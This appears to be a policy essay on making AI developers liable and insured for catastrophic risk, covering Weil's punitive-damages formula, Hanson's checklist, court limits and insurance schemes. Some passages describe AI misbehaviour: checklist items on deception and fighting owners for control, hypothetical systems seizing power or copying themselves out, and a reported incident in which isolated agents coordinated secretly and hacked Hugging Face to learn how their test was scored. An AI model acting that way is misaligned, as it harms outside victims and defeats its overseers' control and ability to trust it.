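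*N* depends on what a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or released the system, using what the developer knew or should have known. Weil says that evaluators should not change their estimates because the accident happened, since the developer could not have known that it would. He suggests listing the ways a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, evaluators would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that a capable system would do it. If those chances are 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 1,000,000. Adding up the expected harm from each possibility gives a minimum for *N*, because the evaluators will have missed some.

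### A worked example

When Daniel Filan interviewed him for an AI safety podcast, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil imagined a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of causing human extinction. With a world population of 8 billion, the expected deaths are 100 from the smaller catastrophe and 8,000 from extinction. American regulators value a life at about $10 million, so *N* is $1 billion plus $80 billion, or $81 billion, which is about $10 for each person alive.

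Now suppose that the clinical trial injures 162 patients, who each lose $5 million. *CT* is $810 million, and *CP* is $5 million. If the elasticities are equal, each patient receives $5 million in compensation plus 100 times that amount, $500 million, in punitive damages.

The result is very sensitive to the chance of extinction, as the table shows. The table's last column gives the award to a patient whose injury has a fifth of the average elasticity.

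| Chance of extinction | *N* | Punitive award, equal elasticities | Punitive award, one-fifth of average elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | $6.2 million | $1.2 million |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | $9 billion | $56 million | $11 million |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $81 billion | $500 million | $100 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | $801 billion | $4.9 billion | $990 million |

Experts could easily disagree by more than the table's full range. The figures also value everyone on Earth at the American rate and leave out future generations. Counting future generations would make *N* far larger, and there is no obvious limit on how many to include.

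In this example, the company would save far more by reducing the extinction risk than by preventing injuries in the trial. A better consent procedure might halve the patients' expected injuries without changing the extinction risk. The company would save $405 million in compensation, but its punitive bill would stay at $81 billion, and each injured patient would receive a larger multiple of her loss. Research that halved the extinction risk would cut the punitive bill to $41 billion, even if it prevented no injuries in the trial. The company would therefore have a strong reason to do that research, provided it could pay the bill.

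Google or Meta might be able to pay $81 billion. A developer that can pay at most $10 billion would lose everything whether *N* was $81 billion or $41 billion, so halving the extinction risk would save it nothing. Its bill would start to fall only once the chance of extinction was below about 1 in 10 million. Weil recognises that a large enough risk makes the punitive award impossible to collect, and gives a 50% chance of catastrophe as an example. With these figures, a one-in-a-million chance is enough for this developer. Imposing liability before a catastrophe allows damages to be collected for smaller risks, but the developer is still judgment-proof for the largest ones.

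Another problem is how to measure *CT*. Weil defines it as the harm the company should have expected, but then suggests using the harm the system actually did. Suppose the trial had a 1 in 10 chance of going wrong, with $810 million of injuries if it did. If the jury uses the actual harm, the patients receive $81 billion in punitive damages when the trial goes wrong and nothing when it doesn't. Before the trial, the company therefore expects to pay $8.1 billion, a tenth of the risk it imposes. To make it expect to pay the full $81 billion, the jury would have to use the expected harm of $81 million, which makes the award $5 billion per patient, or $810 billion in total. The multiplier principle requires this larger award, which hardly any company could pay.

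### Hanson's checklist

In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson had already proposed charging developers for near misses. "Foom" is a nickname for the scenario in which an AI system improves itself very rapidly, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thinks this unlikely, but wants a policy that would do a lot of good if the risk is high and little damage if it is low. The scenario requires many things to go wrong at once, so he expects many more cases in which only some of them do. Charging developers more for cases that come closer to the full scenario would also make them work harder to prevent it.

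Hanson would combine strict liability and compulsory insurance with a fixed formula, *D = (M + H) × Fⁿ*. *D* is the total damages and *H* is the victims' harm. The legislature would choose *M*, which must be above zero, and *F*, which must be above one. The exponent *n* counts how many of eight conditions contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
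- it deceived people intentionally
- its owner monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
- it fought its owner for control of itself
- it stole property from someone other than its owner

If *M* is $1 million, *F* is 2 and the victims lost $5 million, the damages are $48 million when three conditions are met and about $1.5 billion when all eight are. The jury does not have to estimate the chance of extinction to reach either figure.

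Weil told Filan that the formula was fairly arbitrary. It gives all eight conditions the same weight, though some surely matter more than others, and many are matters of degree. He would rather have juries estimate the right quantity badly than calculate a number only loosely related to the risk. As a compromise, Filan suggested that experts design a simple formula that approximates Weil's. Weil liked the idea and said a legislature could write such a formula into a statute, but he did not think anyone yet knew how to design a good one.

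The difference matters most before an accident. A company's lawyers could work through Hanson's checklist quickly, while Weil's formula would require them to guess a precise value for a probability nobody has measured. But a developer could satisfy the checklist without making its system safer, for example by improving its monitoring just enough to avoid a finding of negligence.

Hanson's idea appealed to people with very different views of the danger. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people predicting that AI will kill everyone, as saying that such a regime might help if governments enforced it worldwide. In a response on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Foom Liability*, the writer says he first thought the proposal amounted to a near-total ban on advanced AI but came to prefer it to a ban or a pause. He suggested that the most ambitious companies insure against $10 billion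 to $100 billion of damage.

### What American law would have to change

State courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness. Weil describes recklessness as roughly gross negligence, meaning conduct far worse than unreasonable. A developer that took every known precaution would owe only compensatory damages, even if strict liability applied and its model had carried a real risk of extinction.

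Other scholars have criticised this requirement for reasons unrelated to AI. Calandrillo (2012) argued that courts should award punitive damages when wrongdoers might escape liability, even if their behaviour was not egregious. But courts did not follow Polinsky and Shavell, and Weil does not expect them to follow his own proposal. He suspects that many lawyers see punitive damages as a way to express society's disapproval, which makes little sense when the company did nothing blameworthy. He also thinks it would be odd for courts to change the rule only for AI, so judges would have to consider the effects on every other industry. A state legislature, however, could abolish the requirement for AI cases alone.

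The US Constitution is a harder obstacle to overcome. It forbids states to take property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court has held that this limits punitive damages. In *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama jury had awarded $4 million in punitive damages on top of $4,000 for the plaintiff's loss, and the state's highest court had cut the punitive award to $2 million. The U.S. Supreme Court refused to uphold even the reduced award. It held that a defendant must have fair notice of how severe a penalty might be, and that a state may punish a company to protect the state's own consumers but not consumers nationwide. It also told courts to consider how reprehensible the conduct was, how the award compares with the harm, and what civil penalties the law provides for similar conduct.

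The U.S. Supreme Court relied heavily on the comparison between punitive damages and harm in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). State Farm had refused to settle claims against a driver it insured, which exposed him to a judgment far above his policy limit. He and his wife won $1 million in compensation and $145 million in punitive damages. The Court struck down the punitive award and wrote that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. When the compensation is substantial, the limit might be punitive damages equal to it. The Court allowed for higher ratios when an especially egregious act causes only a small economic loss.

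Part of the decision contradicts the economic argument for punitive damages. Utah's highest court had relied on testimony that State Farm would be punished in at most one case in 50,000, which would justify an enormous award under the multiplier principle. The Supreme Court answered that the rarity of punishment had little to do with the harm the couple suffered. Polinsky himself had joined a brief asking the Court to reverse the award. Calandrillo says the Court's ratio limit makes no economic sense, but lower courts must still apply it.

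In Weil's case, the ratio is 100 to 1. At 9 to 1, each patient in the clinical trial could receive at most $45 million in punitive damages, and all of them together about $7.3 billion, or 9% of *N*. At 1 to 1, they would together receive 1% of *N*.

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007) creates a more basic difficulty. A smoker's widow had won $821,000 in compensation and $79.5 million in punitive damages after her lawyer asked the jury to think about how many other smokers in Oregon had died. The Court held, five to four, that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit, because the defendant would have no chance to contest their claims and the jury would have to guess how many there were and how badly they were hurt. The Court added that courts may consider potential harm when judging whether an award is reasonable, but only harm that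 the conduct might have caused the plaintiff.

Almost all of *N* is potential harm to other people. A patient in the clinical trial faced roughly a one in a million chance of dying in a catastrophe. If a life is valued at $10 million, her own share of the risk was worth about $10. Weil's formula requires the jury to calculate the award from the danger to the public. The jury could not do that, though it could still treat the danger as evidence that the developer behaved especially badly.

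A plaintiff could try to distinguish the two cases. The other Oregon smokers might have brought their own lawsuits, and the Court had worried in *State Farm* about punishing a company repeatedly for the same conduct. Nobody will sue after an extinction, so charging for the risk in advance can't duplicate a later award. This is a good argument, but it doesn't answer the Court's complaint about guesswork or stop different juries from choosing different values for *N*. If one jury puts the extinction risk at 1 in 10 million and another at 1 in 100,000, no rule guarantees that their awards add up to a sensible total.

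Weil thinks legislation might help by warning companies about the damages in advance, since lack of notice is one of the Court's concerns. A statute could also set large civil penalties for releasing dangerous models, which would give courts a higher figure to compare punitive damages with, and a federal statute would ease the objection that one state was making policy for the others. But no ordinary statute can overrule the Court's reading of the Constitution. Weil's proposal would therefore need a state court or legislature to drop the recklessness requirement, and the Supreme Court would probably also have to change its position on ratios and on harm to people outside the lawsuit.

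Wrongful death law leaves another gap for legislatures to close. When someone dies, her relatives can usually sue for what they lost, and her estate can sue for what she suffered before death, but almost no state awards damages for the value of her life to her. Applied literally, these rules would set damages for a quick and painless extinction at zero, because no relatives would survive to lose anything. That would remove $80 billion of the $81 billion. Weil doubts that a court persuaded by the rest of his argument would reach this absurd result, but he would prefer legislatures to specify that damages for death include the value of the life itself.

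### Juries, suppressed accidents and missing warning shots

Even if the law permitted these awards, juries would have to estimate probabilities that experts cannot agree on. Weil replies that juries already put a price on pain and suffering, and that each side would bring experts. He also argues that the estimates don't have to be accurate, because if juries sometimes guess too high and sometimes too low, a company deciding whether to release a model will still expect to pay about the right amount.

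That holds only if the company can pay the highest awards. Suppose half of all juries would set *N* at $1 billion and half at $161 billion. The average is $81 billion, but a company with $10 billion would pay $1 billion in half of cases and $10 billion in the other half, an average of $5.5 billion. Because bankruptcy limits what the company pays, it pays too little on average even if the juries' high and low errors would otherwise cancel out.

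Model tests would help less than Weil hopes. Even if evaluators could safely recreate the conditions for a catastrophe, they would need about three million runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the chance per run was below one in a million. Weil argues that regulation requires even more knowledge, since officials must know what to do about a risk as well as how large it is. That is true of a full safety code but not of a simple rule. Requiring companies to cut off dangerous tests from the internet, for example, makes sense whether the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand or one in a million.

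Weil also told Filan he was worried that companies might prevent the small accidents and leave the large risk alone. His formula partly addresses this, because reducing the number of injuries doesn't reduce the total punitive bill as long as some injuries remain. But he admits an exception for a company that eliminates the compensable accidents entirely, which would pay nothing however likely its system was to kill everyone. If juries measured *CT* by the actual harm, a company could also gain just by making an accident less likely, because it would face the $81 billion bill less often.

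The same result could come about without any effort by the company. Filan worried about a very capable system that either behaves well or does something terrible without getting caught. Weil answered that some systems would pursue narrow or short-term goals and not care about being caught, and that others might try to seize power and fail. He added that the proposal doesn't need many accidents, only that a company expects its system would probably cause a compensable accident before a catastrophe. If the company responds by making the system safe, there may never be an accident. He accepts that other policies are necessary where developers can be confident that no warning shot will come.

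Hanson's claim that near misses outnumber catastrophes is plausible, but a near miss gives rise to a lawsuit only if it injures someone. If engineers catch a system copying itself to an outside server and shut it down, they may have prevented a disaster, but nobody has a loss to sue over. Weil's mechanism needs accidents in a fairly narrow range, serious enough that someone can sue but mild enough that the company survives.

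Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, makes four criticisms of the proposal:

- It would be an unprecedented use of punitive damages that might violate due process and would disturb the whole of tort law.
- Accidents that correlate with uninsurable risks might be hard to find.
- Courts' estimates of the correlation would be improvised and erratic, and would leave out much of the available information.
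- The awards would give companies such an indirect and noisy signal that they might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research.

The point about lawyers adds something new, and the worked example supports it. A legal team that persuaded juries to put the chance of extinction at 1 in 10 million instead of 1 in 1 million would save the company $72 billion. A research team that cut the real risk by the same amount would save no more and might take years, and the company would have to prove that the research had worked. Trout would instead have the government charge developers a fee for each training run, based on experts' estimates of the risk. The fee would not depend on a warning shot or a jury.

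### The Hugging Face intrusion

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is a real case to which Weil's formula can be applied. OpenAI's agents broke in between July 11 and 13, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on July 20 that a swarm of its agents had probably carried out the attack, and began containing them.

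METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the agents' behaviour in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that OpenAI had not authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the main purpose seemed to be learning how the test's scoring program worked, more than stealing the answers.

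The incident supports Weil's prediction that dangerous systems will cause smaller accidents first. If Hugging Face sued, it might win punitive damages without Weil's proposed change to the recklessness rule, because a jury could find that running a hacking test with few safeguards was reckless. That finding would depend on what OpenAI's staff knew before July 11 about the agents and the weaknesses in their isolation.

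The court would then need to know what Hugging Face had lost. The cost of investigating the breach and rebuilding its systems would be fairly easy to document, but the court might treat much of it as purely financial loss, which negligence law often doesn't cover. To calculate *CT*, the jury would also need the losses of the other organisations that OpenAI's model had breached.

Estimating *N* would be much harder. The jury would have to identify the wrongful decision, since training the model, running the test and failing to watch it each created different risks. It would then have to ask whether hundreds of cooperating agents could have disabled a power grid or spread beyond OpenAI's control, and how likely they were to try. METR's findings support both lower and higher estimates. Agents trying to understand a scoring program may have had no reason to attack a power grid, but their unauthorised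 cooperation suggests that OpenAI could not reliably predict or contain what they would do. An expert would have to turn this into a probability, using only what OpenAI knew or should have known beforehand. Much of the evidence would be in OpenAI's files.

The elasticities would depend on the type of catastrophe. Better isolation and monitoring would have made the intrusion less likely and would also reduce the risk that agents escape during a future test, but they would do little to stop a terrorist from using a released model to design a pathogen. The jury would therefore need to split *N* by type of catastrophe before judging how closely the intrusion was related to each.

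Suppose it did all this and got the same *N* of $81 billion. If Hugging Face had lost $2 million, out of $8 million lost by all the victims, and the elasticities were equal, it would receive about $20 billion in punitive damages, roughly 10,000 times its loss. A nine-to-one limit would reduce that to $18 million. The constitutional limit is therefore most restrictive for accidents that cause small losses but reveal large risks, which are the accidents Weil's proposal most depends on.

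Hanson's formula would be easier to apply, but a jury would still have to decide how many of its conditions were met. The systems met two, because they were agents and could do a wide range of tasks. A jury might also find negligent monitoring, theft and intentional deception, or reject all three. Going from two conditions to five multiplies the damages by eight if *F* is 2, and by a thousand if *F* is 10.

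## Compulsory insurance for frontier developers

Strict liability and punitive damages both stop deterring a developer once it has no more money to lose. Compulsory insurance would raise the amount it can pay. A law could bar a company from training or releasing a frontier model unless an insurer had agreed to pay, for example, the first $2 billion of damage to third parties.

Victims could then collect that money even if the developer went bankrupt. The developer would also start paying for the risk before any accident, because even a start-up that ignores a small chance of a bankrupting judgment has to pay this year's premium. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, adds that a mandate would restrain overconfident developers, because the premium depends on the insurer's estimate of the risk rather than the company's. Because the insurer would lose money whenever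 a model caused damage, it would have a reason to inspect developers and refuse to cover careless ones.

Compulsory insurance depends on liability. A liability insurer pays what the policyholder owes, so if developers owe nothing, the insurer has no losses to price or prevent. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) made this point after a draft report by a California working group suggested that insurance alone would make AI companies bear their costs.

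### Moral hazard

Insurance can also make accidents more likely, because a company has less reason to be careful when someone else will pay. Economists call this moral hazard. Suppose a start-up with $500 million in assets has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, and a precaution would halve that chance. The table ignores the insurer's expenses and profit.

| Arrangement | Expected yearly cost without the precaution | Expected yearly cost with it | Value of the precaution to the company |
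|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $500,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| $2 billion policy, insurer can see the precaution | $2 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| $2 billion policy, insurer can't see it | $2 million | $2 million | nothing |
| Same, but the company pays the first $100 million | $2 million | $1.95 million | $50,000 |

The mandate makes the precaution worth four times as much to the company if the insurer can check it and lower the premium. Otherwise, the company becomes less careful than it was without insurance. Even then, the start-up pays $2 million a year in premiums for its project instead of an expected $500,000 in damages. Mandatory insurance may therefore stop projects that aren't worth their risk even when it is badly priced.

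Besides setting premiums, insurers can reduce losses by inspecting customers, requiring safety standards, refusing to pay after gross negligence, funding research and lobbying for stricter rules. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when these efforts prevent more harm than moral hazard causes, and accepts that they sometimes fail. One success he has described elsewhere is workers' compensation, which American states introduced in the 1910s. It made employers pay for injuries at work without proof of fault, and insurers sent safety engineers into factories. Injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945, though some of that fall came from better machinery.

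### How Price-Anderson works

Advocates of compulsory AI insurance most often cite nuclear power. In 1957, private insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million, far less than a serious accident could cost. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped liability at the combined $560 million. Congress has since replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry, and the Act now runs until 2065.

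| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| First | The insurer of the site where the accident happened | $500 million since January 2024 |
| Second | Every operator of a large reactor, whoever caused the accident | Up to $158 million per reactor, or about $15 billion from some 95 reactors |
| Above both | Nobody is obliged to pay | Congress has promised to consider further compensation |

Operators pay the second layer only after an accident, at no more than about $25 million per reactor per year. They may also owe a 5% surcharge, which would bring the two layers to a little over $16 billion. For large commercial plants, the Act sets aside no federal money to back either layer, although people often describe the government as backing both. The Act does commit Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it finds necessary. The Supreme Court upheld the limit on liability in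 *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), partly because of that commitment.

If the Nuclear Regulatory Commission declares an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence", the operator gives up most of its defences and victims don't have to prove negligence. The operator's insurance also covers anyone else who might be liable, such as the reactor's manufacturer, so victims are paid from one source. The commission decided that the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island did not qualify, but insurers still paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs.

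The second layer gives nuclear operators a financial reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island, they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares good practices. Trout reports that the institute once took its ignored warnings to a utility's board and the federal regulator, and the utility's chief executive lost his job. American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that sells the first layer, employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and adjusts premiums based on the results.

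The insurers also seem to have judged the risk well. In the 1970s they expected a serious incident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report put it at once in 20,000. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout 2026) says the insurers' figure was within the right order of magnitude, and credits them with much of the later, more than tenfold fall in serious incidents. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was inspecting the same plants and could shut them down, so the nuclear record shows that insurance works alongside a strong regulator, not what it would do without one.

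### Copying the nuclear rules for AI, and what the cap gives away

In 2024 Trout proposed similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", which he defines as events that cause or easily could have caused catastrophic losses. A statute might identify them by the amount of damage, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or the target (such as a power grid). The developer would be strictly liable, with few defences, and no one else would be liable. Its liability would have a fixed cap, and it would have to carry insurance.

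Trout would make the developer solely liable because it can usually prevent the harm most cheaply, an advantage that grows as models act with less human direction. Sole liability also saves the cost of lawsuits among developers, deployers and suppliers, and stops one accident from triggering many insurance policies. The drawback is that a hospital or bank that used a model recklessly would owe the victims nothing, so it would have no legal reason to be careful about catastrophes.

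He argues that without a cap, premiums for such large and uncertain risks would be prohibitive, and that frontier AI may bring wide benefits that justify keeping premiums affordable. He thinks a cap far above $200 billion would make companies do less AI work without making them more careful. He also argues that because bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, a cap well above what developers could pay, combined with insurance, would still improve on the present position.

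The last argument holds for a start-up but not for the largest companies. In the earlier example of a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 trillion accident, halving the chance is worth $500 million to the world. To a company that could pay $200 billion, it is worth $100 million if the cap is $200 billion and $10 million if the cap is $20 billion.

Trout later estimated that the lower figure, $20 billion, is about the most insurance any one company can buy. In the nuclear system, the cap equals the money in the two layers, so victims can collect every dollar that operators owe. An AI cap set the same way would leave Alphabet, whose market value is in the trillions, owing less after a catastrophe than it might under ordinary tort law. With a $200 billion cap, up to $180 billion would have to come from the developer's own assets, and most developers couldn't pay that. A legislature would have to choose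 between a low cap that insurance can cover and a high cap that deters rich companies.

### A narrow, deep mandate

Trout's 2025 article tries to predict when insurers will reduce harm. He first considers whether companies already have good reasons to be careful. They mostly do for small, frequent product failures, because customers leave and sue. But he finds that frontier developers have several reasons to take too little care over rare catastrophes that hit outsiders. They are racing for market share, their rivals share the benefit of any safety research they publish, and young companies tend to neglect unlikely disasters.

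He thinks lack of money matters less for the biggest companies, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could each survive a $20 billion judgment. He is less sure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not yet profitable when he wrote. They might raise enough from investors to pay one, but investors might withdraw their support after a catastrophe.

The article then asks whether insurers would do anything about the problem, which depends on how the legislature writes the mandate. Trout compares two versions:

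| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few frontier developers |
| Harms covered | Many, including small ones | Specified catastrophes |
| Required cover | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may add many | Insurers must cover weapons of mass destruction and critical infrastructure |
| Who may insure | Anyone, including a company's own captive | Highly rated insurers, but no pure captives |

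A pure captive is an insurer owned by the only company it insures. If Google's captive covers Google, the risk stays with Google, and no independent party has checked its models. Trout thinks the largest companies would satisfy a broad mandate this way. Outside insurers would underprice their policies to win the other companies' business, exclude catastrophes wherever they could, and wait to see what losses came in.

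With a narrow mandate, developers would have difficulty finding an insurer. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer several hundred million dollars of cover for an annual premium of 6 to 10% of the policy limit, whereas ordinary cyber insurance usually costs 0.05 to 0.5%. He thinks the market would probably fail for cover much above $500 million. Weil would accept that an uninsurable model could not be deployed. Trout calls a complete halt for lack of insurance a "pyrrhic victory" and wants the government to ensure that an insurer exists.

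Trout's first choice is a mutual, a non-profit insurer that the developers would own. A mutual returns its surplus to its members and can pay for safety research that no member would fund alone. If the developers refused to form one, the state could compel insurance companies to offer the cover jointly, at higher prices. Either insurer would probably have no competitors, which Trout sees as an advantage because rivals couldn't undercut it by copying its safety work. He also wants strict liability, because courts applying negligence compare a company with the rest of its industry, so a monopoly insurer could save money by keeping the whole industry's standards low.

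Even at a 10% premium, a $2 billion policy would cost $200 million a year, a modest sum for a company building data centres worth tens of billions. The insurer's power to refuse cover would probably change a large developer's behaviour more than the premium would. The insurer's independence is therefore crucial, and a mutual run by a handful of frontier developers might share their overconfidence. Trout replies that no single member would control the board. The nuclear precedent supports him less than he suggests. Most nuclear utilities served separate regions and could inspect one another without helping a competitor, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely.

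Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that sells AI insurance and certifies AI agents against its own safety standard. He says the company did not fund this research. AIUC would benefit from wider demand for AI insurance, although the mutual he favours would take the catastrophic risks away from commercial insurers.

### What cyber insurance did for security

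In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand the market for cyber insurance. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which protections worked and reward companies for using them, as fire insurers had with sprinklers. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that the market grew but did little to improve security.

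They trace the failure to insurers' poor information about risk. Most insurers relied on long questionnaires, and a company could truthfully answer that it used multi-factor authentication while leaving some old accounts without it. Since insurers couldn't judge a company's security, most set premiums by its revenue and industry. A company that spent more on protection therefore paid much the same premium as before (see the third row of the moral hazard table). Past claims were also a poor guide to future losses, because attackers changed their methods. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

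Their second summary, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, also from 2025, explains why insurers didn't learn more from their own claims. Schwarcz and Wolff say that the lawyers whom insurers supplied to oversee investigations sometimes kept the findings out of the files so that plaintiffs could not use them, and that insurers avoided stricter checks for fear of losing customers to competitors. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to behave the same way, and want regulators to require audits, tests and incident reports.

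Trout answers that cyber insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed on some basic requirements, including multi-factor authentication. Even crude premiums rise as a company grows, which discourages the company from doing too much of a risky activity. Insurers can also test an AI model directly and cheaply, which they could not do with a nuclear reactor.

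Neither side measures how secure companies would have been without insurance, so the cyber record can't show whether insurers did harm, a little good or nothing. Schwarcz and Wolff's evidence is still a strong reason not to expect much from an ordinary competitive market, and Trout also expects little from a broad mandate. The evidence tells us less about Trout's proposal for a single insurer with a few very large customers, because that insurer could afford its own experts and would not lose business by asking hard questions.

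The strongest reason to doubt the narrow mandate is that insurers, like juries, would struggle to estimate one-in-a-million risks. They would also have only months to assess a model before a new one replaced it, whereas a reactor runs for decades. Insurers would need access to unreleased models too, but the mandate could require developers to let them test those models.

### What insurers cover in 2026

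Without a mandate, insurers have been moving away from AI. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a think tank study, reports that more than 60 American insurers applied to exclude AI from business policies. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent checks of AI systems, sponsored the study. By April, state officials had approved over 80% of the requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI. Insurers may not use the exclusions they are allowed, and AIG has said that it has no current plans to use the one it filed.

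Most AI risk still falls under older policies that don't mention AI, which insurers call silent cover. It may pay, but the customer won't know until a court has interpreted the policy. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) warn in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers have not charged for this exposure and often can't detect it. The report's contributors include insurers, brokers and researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

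There is a small market for insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, older policies and exclusions. It found explicit cover for threats such as declining model accuracy, false statements by chatbots, copyright claims and deepfake fraud. The paper relies on insurers' public statements rather than their contracts, so it describes its count of covered threats as an upper bound.

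This market is far too small for a frontier developer. According to CSIS, the specialist policies pay at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million in coverage for emerging AI risks, which is less than a sixth of what Trout's mandate would require. Anthropic is using its own funds to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Both companies have reportedly considered setting up captive insurers. Existing policies also almost always exclude events such as war, nuclear or radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure.

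Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, because insurers are already paying some claims under old policies and a specialist market will grow as the one for cyber insurance did. They may well be right about chatbot errors and copyright suits. But the cyber market took about 20 years to grow, and cyber insurers still exclude many catastrophic attacks.

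### Why pools and catastrophe bonds haven't filled the gap

An insurer can cover 10,000 houses because they rarely burn down on the same day. AI losses may not be independent. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so one defect could harm thousands of policyholders at once, and pooling their policies wouldn't help. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that the industry could not afford a mistake by one AI provider that caused "1,000 or 10,000 losses".

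This explains why insurers fear covering businesses that use AI. It explains less well the gap in developers' own cover, because an insurer can limit what it pays one developer for one accident. Developers are hard to insure because only a few of them would pay premiums, and insurers have no record of catastrophic losses to use in setting the price.

Catastrophe bonds can bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors earn a high rate of interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. Alphabet has used them to insure itself against earthquakes. Investors can price an earthquake bond because geologists have long records and specialised firms sell detailed models. Trout and colleagues are still asking those firms to write formal catastrophe scenarios for AI. Investors also like earthquake bonds because an earthquake seldom brings down the stock market, whereas an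 AI catastrophe could ruin technology shares on the same day. Even so, Trout and colleagues list catastrophe bonds among possible sources of cover for the worst AI accidents, alongside a developers' mutual and government support.

### The government as backstop

After the September 11, 2001 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism. Banks would not lend for large buildings without that cover, so construction stalled. In 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act, under which the government pays part of insurers' losses after a very large attack. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar backstop for AI now but activate it only once there is enough data on losses.

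CSIS prefers Price-Anderson's layers to the terrorism programme, which Trout and colleagues criticise as a subsidy that encourages moral hazard. In their sketch, as CSIS reports it, private insurance would cover the first $500 million or so, an industry pool the next tens of billions, and the government losses beyond that. The pool would burden AI companies much more than it does nuclear operators. Five developers sharing a $20 billion pool would each owe up to $4 billion, compared with $158 million per reactor.

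A backstop also needs a clear definition of the event that triggers it. A nuclear accident happens at a known place and time, but a faulty model might cause small losses in thousands of businesses over several months. Vague wording can lead to long disputes. The drug company Merck's insurers argued that the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 was an act of war, which its policies excluded, and they contested about $1.4 billion in claims until January 2024.

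These proposals deal with losses that a government could pay for. Trout wants the government to act as insurer of last resort for risks that are uninsurable in Weil's sense, by charging a fee for each training run. He criticises the old federal fees for nuclear plants, which depended only on a plant's maximum power output and so gave operators no reason to run it more safely. His fee would instead depend on a regular survey of experts.

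To encourage honest answers, the survey would use the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and also predicts how the others will answer. Experts earn more for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose 30% of experts choose "about 1 in 1,000", but on average they predicted that 10% would. Everyone who chose it then scores log(0.30/0.10). The method works because people who hold a view tend to think it more common than others do. An expert who expects the rest to answer honestly therefore does best by giving her real opinion.

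Developers would take part in the survey, though they would gain by understating their own risks. Trout suggests excluding a company's answers when calculating its own fee. The company would then have a reason to exaggerate its rivals' risks. Trout welcomes this as an obstacle to collusion, but it could push everyone's fees too high. The more serious limitation is that experts can answer honestly, as the method encourages them to do, and still be wrong about an event that has never happened.

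The fees would help pay for safety research through a matching formula. A project would receive (√c₁ + √c₂ + …)², where each *c* is one company's contribution. If four companies gave $1 million each, the project would receive $16 million, including $12 million from the government. If a single company gave $4 million, the government would add nothing. The formula therefore favours research that several developers want.

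Extinction would leave no government to pay claims and nobody to receive them, so for that risk the scheme is effectively a tax. Because the fee is due before the training run, even a developer that could cover only a small part of the damages from a catastrophe would have to pay it.

### What legislatures have done

American lawmakers have required insurance for one kind of AI, self-driving cars. Before a company may test them on California's roads, it must show that it could pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or its own funds. Insurers can price crashes because they are frequent, easy to see and limited in size. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for high-risk AI, but this never became law.

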